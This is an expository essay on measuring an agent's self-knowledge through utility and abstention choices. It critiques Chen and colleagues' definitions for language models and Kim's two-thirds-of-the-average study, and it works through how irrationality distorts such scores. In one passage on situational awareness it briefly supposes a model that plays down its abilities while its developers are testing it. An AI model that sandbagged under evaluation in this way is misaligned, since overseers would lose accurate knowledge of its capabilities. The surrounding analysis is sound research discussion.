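# Measuring an agent's self-knowledge by its utility, and what goes wrong when the agent is not rational

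## What is a rational agent, and what would it mean for one to know itself?

An agent is anything that makes choices to achieve some goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Its self-knowledge is the true and usable information it has about itself, especially about whether it will succeed at a task or has the right answer. Psychologists have studied self-knowledge in people for more than a century, mostly by asking them how confident they are, and researchers have recently asked similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Other researchers look at what the agent does and how well it fares, for instance whether it turns down tasks it would have failed. A score computed this way is a utility-based measure, and it depends on a theory of how a rational agent chooses.

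### Utility, beliefs and the rule for choosing

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

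Which act is best depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as well as their order. In a second version of the example, the utilities are 4, 2 and 8. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act is best.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent can observe. A rational agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, given its own beliefs, so it can be badly wrong about the world or about itself and still count as rational. Philosophers mostly discuss expected utility theory as an account of how people ought to choose, while economists have often used it to predict how people do choose. According to the encyclopedia entry, those predictions are wrong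 in many real situations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), splits the theory into a probability function (the agent's beliefs), a utility function (its preferences) and a norm for combining them (its choice rule). Any one of these can go wrong while the other two are in order. Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home. The walker may put the chance of rain at only 0.2, in which case leaving it is worth 8 and the choice is rational. Or the walker may have the forecast right but mind a soaking less than most people do. Or the walker may have ordinary beliefs and preferences and have gone out without it from habit. An onlooker sees the same behaviour in all three cases, so anyone who wants to infer the walker's beliefs from it has to assume something about the preferences and the choice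 rule. A utility-based measure of self-knowledge makes the same kind of inference, so it needs such assumptions too.

### Drawing a choice as a game

Some formal definitions of self-knowledge use a structural causal game, a probabilistic diagram that shows the causal links among chance events, agents' decisions and agents' utilities, and the information available for each decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the framework, and one example in it is a small job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job.

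In the diagram, the worker's temperament is a circle, the shape for a chance event. The university and hiring decisions are squares, and the two utilities are diamonds. The worker gains 5 from a job offer and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

Arrows into a circle or a diamond are causal links. For example, the hiring decision affects both utilities. Arrows into a square are information links, which show what the decision-maker knows when deciding. One runs from temperament to the university decision, since workers know whether they are lazy. Another runs from the university decision to the hiring decision. No arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision, because the hiring system cannot observe temperament.

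Once each agent has a policy, the diagram fixes a probability for every combination of events, and an agent's expected utility is the expected sum of its diamonds. In a structural diagram, all the randomness must come from background variables, so these and the policies together determine everything else. A researcher can then ask what the agent would have done if someone had told it the missing fact. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses this counterfactual question to define belief. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false.

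Such a definition only works for an agent whose actions depend on its beliefs in some orderly way. *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which applies these games to self-knowledge in language models, explicitly assumes that the agent is rational and adapts its policy to its surroundings to maximise its own utility.

### What there is to know about oneself

An agent can have one kind of self-knowledge and lack another. One kind is knowing what it is able to do, ideally before it tries. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested language models for this knowledge in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by asking them how likely they were to solve a programming task and, separately, having them attempt it.

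Knowing one's situation means knowing who or what one is and what circumstances one is in. For a language model, this includes knowing that it is a language model and whether its developers are testing it or the public is using it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) stresses that such knowledge has to be self-locating, and gives the example of Brad Pitt waking up with total amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a severe illness. He now knows this fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

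Knowledge of one's own uncertainty is narrower than either. It concerns how likely one is to be right in the case at hand, and a strong chess player can have it or lack it about a particular move. It is close to knowledge of ability but not the same, as two questions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* show. Moon (2026) asked language models, before they had answered anything, whether they knew the answer. Separately, Moon showed the models their own answers and asked whether those answers were correct.

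### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated probabilities about itself can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. If it rains on 60% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated on those days. Discrimination is the agent's ability to be more confident in the cases it gets right than in those it gets wrong.

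*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes discrimination from calibration using an invented quiz-taker who gets 60% of the questions right. She is 90% confident whenever she is right and 80% confident whenever she is wrong. Her discrimination is perfect in the sense that she is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. Her calibration is poor because her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points higher than her accuracy. A second quiz-taker who knows just as much but always says 60% would be perfectly calibrated, even though his confidence doesn't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones at all.

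Which of them has more self-knowledge depends on the measure. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. She scores 1 and he scores 0.5, the value for pure guessing. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Hers is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.262 and his is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so he scores slightly better even though he cannot tell his right answers from his wrong ones.

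Her reports are easy to correct, because someone who learned her habits could translate "90%" into "right" and "80%" into "wrong". His can't be corrected this way, because they don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. Comparing agents by discrimination alone can also mislead. As Fleming and Lau point out, measured discrimination tends to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, and an agent that answers a two-way choice at random cannot discriminate at all, because it is right only by chance.

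### A question the agent may decline

In a simple numerical example, an agent faces a series of questions. It can answer each one, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or abstain and get 0. These payoffs are also its utilities. There are three equally common kinds of question, and the agent's chance of being right is 0.3 on one kind, 0.6 on another and 0.9 on the third. Barkan and colleagues used the same stakes, in dollars, when they offered language models programming contracts to accept or decline.

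Let the penalty for a wrong answer be L, and let p be the chance of being right. Answering has expected utility p − (1 − p)L, and abstaining has 0. Answering is therefore better when p(1 + L) > L, that is, when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of success above which the agent should answer. It is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.75 when L = 3. When L = 0 it is 0, so a rational agent facing no penalty never abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers is a main reason language models keep making confident guesses.

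Moon credits the general rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, and it appears in several forms. Kalai and colleagues start from a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same formula solved for L. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer. In Moon's prompts, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. All three are equivalent, since multiplying the scores of Kalai and colleagues by 1 − t gives the second version, and adding t to those gives Moon's.

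In the example, answering is worth −0.4 on the hardest questions, 0.2 on the medium ones and 0.8 on the easiest. The ideal agent is rational and knows which kind of question it faces, so it abstains on the hardest and earns (0 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 1/3 per question. An agent that knows only its average chance of being right, 0.6, has to treat every question alike. It does best by answering them all, which earns 0.2 per question.

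As a structural causal game this takes two circles, one for the kind of question and one for whether the agent's answer would be right, along with a square for the decision and a diamond for the payoff. Self-knowledge is the information link from the kind of question to the decision. Cutting that link costs a rational agent 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13 per question, and this is what self-knowledge is worth to it in the game. A natural score is the share of that amount which an agent manages to collect:

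score = (payoff − 0.2) / (1/3 − 0.2).

The score is a device for illustration and not an established metric, but it has the same logic as more elaborate utility-based measures.

| Policy | Average payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at 0.6 and 0.9, abstain at 0.3 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Answer only at 0.9 | 0.267 | 0.5 |
| Always answer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | −1.5 |

The score gives sensible results for rational agents. An agent that recognises the easiest questions but cannot tell the other two kinds apart has an average chance of 0.45 of being right on those two kinds. This is below the threshold, so it abstains on both and gets partial credit, with a score of 0.5. Another agent might recognise only the hardest questions and give all the others the same 0.75 chance of being right. It answers those, abstains on the hardest and scores a full 1, although it misses a distinction that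 the ideal agent makes, because the score measures only the self-knowledge needed for this particular bet.

### Why not simply ask?

Asking an agent about itself takes less effort, and for some purposes it is good enough. The case against asking is strongest for language models. Ackerman (2025) observes in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that developers train these models on a huge amount of human writing, much of it introspective, and train them to give plausible and pleasing replies. A model can therefore produce a convincing account of its inner state by imitating that writing. Researchers often find that models' reports about themselves don't match their behaviour. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), two models said that an edit to the prompt would not change their answer, but the edit changed it from 623 to 622.

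Fleming and Lau note a weakness in people's reports. From one overall rating, such as a mark out of ten for one's own memory, researchers cannot tell whether a person is reluctant to admit poor performance or really unaware of it. Animals cannot report at all, so researchers let them opt out of trials on which they are unsure. Ackerman adapted this idea for language models by letting a model either answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. The goal was to maximize the team's total score, so the model gained nothing by sounding thoughtful. Kalai and colleagues see a practical advantage in not requiring the model to state a probability. An auditor can use its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds to check whether it answers only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

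Still, abstention is only indirect evidence of what an agent knows. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages, in which the agent forms a degree of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. An agent with good confidence estimates will still make poor decisions if its threshold is unsuitable, and sometimes the wording of the task outweighs both. Moon added one line to the prompts of a dozen small language models, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With the stated threshold at 0.75, average abstention rose from 20% to 91%, though the line contained no information about the models' chances of being right. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

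## How have researchers defined self-knowledge in terms of utility?

To infer self-knowledge from choices, researchers need a rule for which choices count as evidence of it. Chen and colleagues proposed several such rules in October 2024, in a set of definitions of "self-consciousness" for language models. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) used the numbers that models pick in a guessing game as evidence. Both methods assume that the agent chooses rationally, and both can lead researchers to attribute self-knowledge to an agent that lacks it.

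### Ten concepts and one assumption

Chen and colleagues started from a 2017 theory by Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, which distinguishes two kinds of conscious processing. One makes information available to the whole system for memory, decisions and speech, as when a driver sees a red light, brakes and can later explain why. The other is self-monitoring, in which the system tracks its own workings and gets a sense of whether they are correct. Chen and colleagues defined ten concepts under these two headings. Six concern self-knowledge: situational awareness, belief, known knowns, known unknowns, self reflection and self improvement. The other four are planning, intention, harm and deception.

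The definitions apply to a structural causal game in which the language model is an agent and the prompt creates its environment. Assuming that the agent maximises its utility lets a researcher infer from an act what information the agent had, because a maximiser without that information would have acted differently. The researcher can also treat a high payoff as a sign of knowledge.

The formulas below use simpler notation than the paper's. D is the decision the agent actually makes, U is the utility it gets, and EU is expected utility.

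### Situational awareness and belief

Let s be an agent's situation, which for Chen and colleagues also includes its effect on the world. The agent is aware of its situation if

D = D(s),

where D(s) is the decision it would make if someone told it s outright. Suppose a model plays down its abilities while its developers are testing it. If it would do the same after reading "this is a test", it counts as aware of the test.

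However, an agent also satisfies the equation if its situation makes no difference to it. A chatbot that gives everyone the same canned greeting would still give it after reading "this is a test", so it counts as aware of the test. Chen and colleagues also write that an unaware agent would make the same decision with or without the information. The chatbot meets this condition too, so it counts as both aware and unaware. The definition is also circular if read literally, because it applies only to a situation "of which i is aware".

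The definition of belief is essentially the one that Sahbane and colleagues use, and it avoids the problem with an extra condition. It comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2024 paper on AI deception by Ward, Toni and colleagues. An agent responds to a statement S if

D(S true) ≠ D(S false),

where the brackets show what it has observed. An agent that responds to S believes it if D = D(S true). A similar condition in the definition of situational awareness would exclude the chatbot. But it would also exclude a model that knows its developers are testing it and behaves honestly anyway. No purely behavioural definition can detect knowledge that makes no difference to behaviour.

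The definition of belief has a different problem, which affects even a perfectly rational agent. In the question game with a penalty L of 3 for a wrong answer, the decision threshold is 0.75, so an agent with a 0.6 chance of being right abstains. It would also abstain if it had observed that its answer was wrong, but it would answer if it had observed that its answer was right. The definition therefore implies that the agent believes its answer is wrong, even though it considers the answer more likely right than wrong. If L falls to 1, the agent answers and so believes that its answer is right, although its confidence is still 0.6.

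The definition measures whether the agent's confidence is above or below its decision threshold. This is useful only if the researcher knows the threshold, and an unusually cautious or reckless agent may have a different threshold from the one the payoffs imply.

Randomness in the agent's choices causes problems for both definitions. In the formal game, fixing the background variables removes all chance, so D and D(s) are two definite acts. But in practice a researcher usually compares two separate runs, and an agent that picks at random between two options will make the same choice in both runs half the time, whatever it knows.

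### Known knowns and known unknowns

Let S₁ and S₂ be two wordings of one statement. It is a known known for an agent if

D(S₁) = D(S₂), and

EU(right) = EU(S₁) = EU(S₂) > EU(wrong).

Chen and colleagues define "known knowns" by the decisions an agent makes. "Known" means that the agent makes the same decision for both wordings of a statement. "Knowns" means that the decision is right, so it must gain as much utility as the right policy and more than the wrong one. They reason that an agent that knows a statement will use the right policy and so gain more utility. This assumes that the agent is rational. An agent that knows the answer but makes a mistake, or that tends to pick the first option, will fail the test.

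An agent can also pass without any self-knowledge. A pocket calculator gives the same right answer to 17 × 6 and 6 × 17. If it gets one unit of utility for each right answer, it satisfies both conditions, although it has no information about itself. A known known usually means something you know that you know, but the definition replaces knowing that you know with consistency. Consistency adds little when a question has only one right answer, because an agent that answers both wordings correctly has given the same answer to both.

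The paper's example of two wordings of one statement is faulty. It uses "a and b" and "not a and not b", where a is true and b is false. Both are false in this case, but they differ in meaning, because if b were also true, only "a and b" would be true. If a shared truth value were enough, any two false sentences would be wordings of one statement.

For known unknowns the condition is

EU(right) > EU(cautious) > EU(wrong),

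where the cautious policy is, for example, to reply "I do not know". In words, the agent's decision has to bring a utility that is neither the highest available nor the lowest.

Now suppose that an agent answers a two-way question by flipping a coin. With L = 1 its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, which is exactly what abstaining earns. More generally, a guesser with chance p of being right expects

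p × EU(right) + (1 − p) × EU(wrong),

and this lies strictly between the two whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Every guesser who might be right and might be wrong therefore meets the utility condition. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the result is stranger still. Abstaining and answering wrongly both earn 0, so an agent that abstains no longer meets the condition, while the coin-flipper still does.

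Chen and colleagues could reply that the coin-flipper never gets an intermediate payoff. Fixing the background variables also fixes how the coin lands, so the agent gets either 1 or −1. This is a good reply, and it fits the wording of the definition, which refers to the utility that a decision "results in". Replacing the expected utilities in the formula with actual ones would exclude the coin-flipper.

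The definition would not exclude an agent that abstains on everything. On the easiest questions in the game, where the agent has a 0.9 chance of being right, abstaining gives up an expected 0.8 per question. A rational agent that knew its chances would answer these questions, yet the payoff of 0 for abstaining lies between the 1 for a right answer and the −1 for a wrong one. To count only sensible abstentions, the definition would have to refer to the agent's chance of being right, which the utilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

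### Self reflection and self improvement

Self reflection concerns a decision that the agent has already made. The agent considers what it did and why, and works out a better decision, D*, that it would have made if the cause had been different. In symbols,

P(D* if the cause had been different | D, cause) × (U* − U) > 0,

where U* is the utility of the better decision. Self improvement looks ahead. The cause has not occurred yet and the agent has not acted, but it imagines the cause and finds a better decision:

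P(D* if the cause occurred | no decision yet, no cause yet) × (U* − U) > 0.

Each product is positive whenever the better decision has any chance of being chosen. For example, an agent with noisy choices might answer one of the hardest questions, get it wrong and lose 1. If the question had looked slightly different, it would have abstained one time in a thousand for no reason. The product is 0.001 × (0 − (−1)) = 0.001, so the agent counts as capable of self reflection. An equally small chance of a better choice in the future would make it capable of self improvement. The two definitions need the assumption of rationality most here, because the formula is more informative for a rational agent, which gives a positive probability only to acts that it considers best.

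The utilities also belong to different circumstances. If the question had been easy, the same agent would probably have answered correctly and gained 1 instead of losing 1. This gain of 2 comes from the easier question and involves no reflection. A person may also reflect accurately and conclude that they would have done worse with less information, but the product is then negative.

Self-knowledge would be better defined as the increase in the agent's chance of choosing well when it can consult the record of its earlier decision, with the circumstances held fixed. An agent that abstains at random would gain nothing from the record.

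The product captures too little to distinguish harm from self reflection. Chen and colleagues call a decision harmful if the agent would have fared better without it. They express this with the same product they use for self reflection, but require it to be less than zero. Faring better without the decision means that U* is greater than U, so the product should be greater than zero. With the sign corrected, the formulas for harm and self reflection are identical.

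### What the authors could say in defence

Chen and colleagues published a revised version in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025. They kept the definitions but removed the sentence that assumes rational agents, along with its references, and did not replace it. The formulas still depend on that assumption, and they still write that an agent which knows a statement "will utilize the true policy".

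The new appendices answer some objections, including that a system could show all ten behaviours and have no inner experience. Chen and colleagues reply that the language ability and general intelligence of current models make it meaningful to discuss self-consciousness in them. But the coin-flipper's problem is that it lacks information, which has nothing to do with inner experience.

Chen and colleagues also reply, more usefully, that a model which satisfied all ten concepts would be so capable that one could reasonably see its behaviour as suggestive of self-consciousness. On this view, no single definition has to be sufficient on its own. The coin-flipper might pass for known unknowns, but it would fail on known knowns as soon as the coin gave different answers to two wordings of the same question. I think this is a fair defence of the overall framework, but it doesn't help someone who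 wants to learn from one score whether a model knows its own limits. Chen and colleagues themselves interpret the scores concept by concept.

Self-knowledge can also be described without utilities. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, divides self-awareness into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, learning about oneself from internal information, and self-reflection. Self-reflection means taking an objective view of oneself, including one's values, and perhaps changing as a result. Ward knew of no test for it in AI systems.

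A definition based on a fixed utility function would not handle this kind of self-reflection well. If an agent concluded that its goals were mistaken and adopted others, it would probably do worse as measured by its old utilities, and the formula for self-reflection would count that as a loss.

### What the experiment asked

The 2024 experiment tested ten models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview and several open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The test had 11,097 questions with two options each. Chen and colleagues scored the models by accuracy, not utility, and the sample prompts mention no payoffs.

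Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview did best, scoring 26.5, 22.6 and 22.4 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing. Six of the ten models had trouble exceeding 70%. Performance on known knowns was below the 50% baseline. But that baseline is for a single two-way question, and each known-knowns statement came in up to ten paraphrases. Random guessing would get a whole series right less than 50% of the time.

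The tests differ a good deal from the definitions:

| Concept | What the definition compares | What the sample question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The agent's act, and its act if told its situation | Which of two actions suits "your situation" |
| Belief | The agent's act, and its acts on observing S to be true or false | What a character in a conversation believes |
| Known knowns | Decisions and utilities across wordings | Who produced a certain film, in several wordings |
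| Known unknowns | The utilities of cautious, right and wrong policies | Whether the model knows the answer to an unanswerable question |
| Self reflection | A past decision, and a better one under a different cause | What a character would believe if he had joined a conversation earlier |
| Self improvement | A future decision, and a better one | Which of two plans for stacking blocks is correct |

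The questions for belief and self reflection are about fictional people. They test a model's ability to follow who heard what in a conversation, not its knowledge of itself. In the question on self improvement, the model reads "your plan failed", although someone else wrote the plan. The definition concerns decisions that nobody has made yet.

The sample question for situational awareness asks whether, "given your situation", the model should encourage virtue in more people by being virtuous itself or by telling everyone who talks to it about the importance of virtue. Chen and colleagues could easily have made the comparison in the definition by asking the question once as it stands and once after telling the model that it is a language model, then checking whether the answer changed, but their prompt contained only the question.

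The sample item for known knowns asks who produced the Indian film *Kaaki Sattai*. The right answer is always Dhanush, but the wrong option changes with the wording (Yann Pierre Tiersen, John Landis, Yoram J Gross). A model with no knowledge of the film could pass by choosing the Indian name each time. A model that failed on one wording might have been misled by the wrong option rather than the wording.

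The test of known unknowns used 1,000 questions, all of them unanswerable. One gives the weight of paper that some friends recycled and asks how long it took them. The model chooses between "I know" and "I do not know". Scores ranged from 23.4% to 83.3%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest. Random guessing would score about 50%, well above the weakest model, and a program that always printed "I do not know" would score 100%. If the test had also included 1,000 answerable questions, that program would have scored 50%.

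Chen and colleagues attribute the wide range of scores to differences in risk aversion. But risk aversion is a preference about gambles, and a model can have any amount of it whether or not it knows its limits. If their explanation is right, the scores reflect the models' preferences rather than their self-knowledge.

Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activity, and they regard strong internal representations as part of good performance. This could help show that a model has the relevant information even when it doesn't act on it. For known unknowns, however, the right answer is always "I do not know", so a classifier might succeed just by detecting those words.

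A later benchmark uses the same terms but does not measure utility. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer difficult questions and, in another round, state whether they knew how to solve them. A model earns a point if it is right and says yes, or if it is wrong and says no. Unlike the test by Chen and colleagues, this compares a model's view of itself with its performance. But a model can still score well by always giving the same reply. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and always says no would score 80%.

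### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the game Kim used, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and there is no point in guessing higher. If everyone realises this, the target can't exceed 44.4. If everyone realises that too, it can't exceed 29.6, and so on down to 0.

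To reach 0, players must be rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality, and Kim names it as the basis for guessing 0. A player who stops this reasoning earlier guesses higher. Random guesses average 50, so the best reply to them is about 33, the best reply to that is about 22, and the next is about 15. According to Kim, people most often guess between about 22 and 33.

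Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One prompt described the opponents as humans, another as "other AI models" and a third as "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each description, for 4,200 trials in all. Kim reasoned that a self-aware model would adjust its guess when told its opponents resembled it.

By this measure 21 of the 28 models were self-aware. The typical median guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of the 21 had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI, and the other nine came down more gradually. The median guesses of six models give an idea of the range:

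| Model | Humans | Other AIs | AIs "like you" | Self-aware, according to Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |

To be labelled self-aware, a model had to guess significantly lower against both AIs "like you" and other AIs than against humans. It did not have to guess lower against AIs "like you" than against other AIs, though only that comparison concerns the model itself. Kim makes the same distinction early in the paper, attributing a gap between humans and AIs to "a general stereotype" and a gap between other AIs and similar ones to genuine self-awareness. In the self-aware group, the first gap averages 15.6 points, and the second averages 1.15 with a median of 0.

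Kim points out that a model which already guesses 0 against other AIs cannot go lower. The mean guesses give some support to the idea that "like you" has an effect, since they were lower against similar AIs than against other AIs for 20 of the 21 models. GPT-4.1's mean, for example, fell from 5.1 to 0.9. But the phrase may simply have suggested stronger opponents, and Kim acknowledges that the prompts' wording could also have influenced the pattern.

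*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results interesting but disagreed with the term "self-aware". "Theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think, might be a better term. *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) used a repeated version of the game to study theory of mind.

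Whatever the ability is called, a researcher can infer it from a guess only if the model is trying to win and chooses its best reply. Let there be n players, and let m be the average guess of the other n − 1. A player's own guess g is part of the average, so to hit the target exactly it must satisfy

g = (2/3) × (g + (n − 1)m) / n, which gives g = 2(n − 1)m / (3n − 2).

For a large group this is about two-thirds of m, and it is 0 only if m is 0. Suppose there are ten players and nine of them guess 30. If the tenth guesses 0, the average is 27 and the target is 18, so the tenth player loses, because 30 is closer to 18 than 0 is. A guess of 19 would have won. With five or more players, 0 loses whenever all the others choose the same number above 0.

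A guess of 20 is about the best reply to humans who average 30, so it is no less rational than a guess of 0 against AIs. As Kim assumes, the two guesses reflect different beliefs about the opponents, but only if the model actually works out its best reply.

The best guess also depends on the number of players, which the prompts don't give. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is the best choice against anyone. A rational model that imagined a single opponent would guess 0 under all three descriptions, and Kim would classify it as not self-aware. GPT-4.1 nano has this pattern, but its guesses don't show whether it was imagining one opponent, overestimating humans or repeating a solution from its training data.

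Guessing 0 would have lost against the AIs in the study. If all 28 models had played one large game, each using the median of its guesses against other AIs, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5. The twelve models whose quick move to 0 Kim interprets as "strategic mastery" would all have lost. However, they could not have known who else was in the study, and 0 would have been right in a game among those twelve alone.

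In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average guess, self-knowledge could determine an agent's best guess only when it plays against copies of itself. If the agent expects its copies to guess x on average, it should guess about two-thirds of x. Since the copies reason in the same way, x must equal two-thirds of x, which is true only when x is 0. GPT-4o, which Kim counts among the self-aware models, guessed 11.6 on average against AIs "like you", but the best reply to a large group with that average is about 7.7. If GPT-4o took "like you" to mean copies of itself, it either predicted its own behaviour wrongly or failed to act on a correct prediction.

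## If the agent is not rational, which way does the measure err and by how much?

A low payoff in the question game can come from poor self-knowledge or from poor use of good self-knowledge. One way to find the size of the error is to start with an agent that knows its chances of being right exactly, and so should score 1, and add one fault at a time. As before, its chance of being right is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and answering is worth −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8 on average. A payoff of 1/3 per question scores 1, and a payoff of 0.2 scores 0.

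### One fault at a time

An agent with a loss-aversion coefficient of λ answers when p > λ(1 − p), so its decision threshold is λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 2 the threshold is 2/3, so the agent declines the medium questions as well as the hardest ones. It earns 0.8/3 = 0.267 and scores 0.5, the same as a rational agent that cannot tell those two kinds apart.

The error grows in jumps as the coefficient rises. A coefficient between 3/7 and 1.5 keeps the threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 and does not lower the score. A coefficient from 1.5 to 9 gives a score of 0.5, and above 9 the agent refuses even the easiest questions and scores −1.5. The size of the error therefore depends on how many questions lie near the threshold. If the chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an agent with a coefficient of 2 would wrongly decline only the questions between 1/2 and 2/3. It would still score 0.89, because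 answering those questions would gain it little.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. If the agent's utility for a wrong answer really is −2, declining the medium questions is rational. Answering an easy question then has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and answering any other kind has a negative one. Self-knowledge raises the agent's expected utility from 0 to 0.7/3 = 0.233, and the agent gets all of that gain. It scores 0.5 only because the researcher has treated the payoffs as the agent's utilities.

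Choice noise is a plainer failure, since the agent sometimes takes an option that it values less. In the widely used logit model,

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/T)),

where v is the value of answering minus the value of abstaining, and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. With T = 0.5 the agent answers 31% of the hardest questions, 60% of the medium ones and 83% of the easiest. Its average payoff is (0.31 × (−0.4) + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.83 × 0.8)/3, or about 0.22, and its score is about 0.15. Above a temperature of about 0.63 the score is negative, although the agent still knows its chances perfectly.

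Part of this drop occurs because the score unfairly compares a noisy agent that knows its chances with a noiseless agent that doesn't. A noisy agent that knew only its average chance of 0.6 would answer 60% of all questions and earn 0.12. Knowing its chances is therefore worth about 0.10 per question to the noisy agent, three quarters of what it is worth to a rational one.

An overconfident agent might add 0.25 to each of its chances, up to a maximum of 1. It then believes the chances are 0.55, 0.85 and 1, all above the threshold of 0.5, so it answers everything, earns 0.2 and scores 0. This agent is still rational. It is poorly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, and a score of 0 gives it no credit for that. If it had added a little less than 0.2, it would have scored 1.

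If the agent has both this overconfidence and a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, it compares 0.55, 0.85 and 1 with a threshold of 2/3, so it declines the hardest questions and answers the rest. It scores 1. Each fault alone lowers the score, but together they cancel, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent judges its chances accurately.

The cancellation depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 to 2, the agent feels it as 4 and its threshold for answering becomes 0.8. It still answers the medium questions because it believes it will get 85% of them right, but each one is now worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average. Its score, recalculated for the new penalty, falls to 0.71.

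In the table below, every agent can tell the three kinds of question apart. The "even spread" column gives the score if chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of would-be errors the agent avoids by abstaining.

| Agent | Payoff | Score | Score, even spread | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.333 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Loss aversion, coefficient 2 | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 92% |
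| Choice noise, temperature 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 55% |
| Overconfidence of 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Overconfidence and loss aversion | 0.333 | 1 | 0.97 | 58% |
| All three faults | 0.241 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 48% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 100% |

Adding overconfidence and loss aversion to the noisy agent doubles its score, from 0.15 to 0.30. The two faults make answering look much more attractive on the medium and easy questions, so noise reverses fewer of the agent's good choices.

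The score can err upward only by a limited amount, because an agent can't earn more on average than the best use of its information would earn. An agent that can't tell the kinds of question apart earns at most 0.2 on average, however strange its beliefs or preferences. An average clearly above 0.2 over many questions is therefore good evidence that the agent can tell some of the kinds apart, even if it is irrational. But an average below 0.2 is much weaker evidence that it can't.

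### Counting abstentions and demanding consistency

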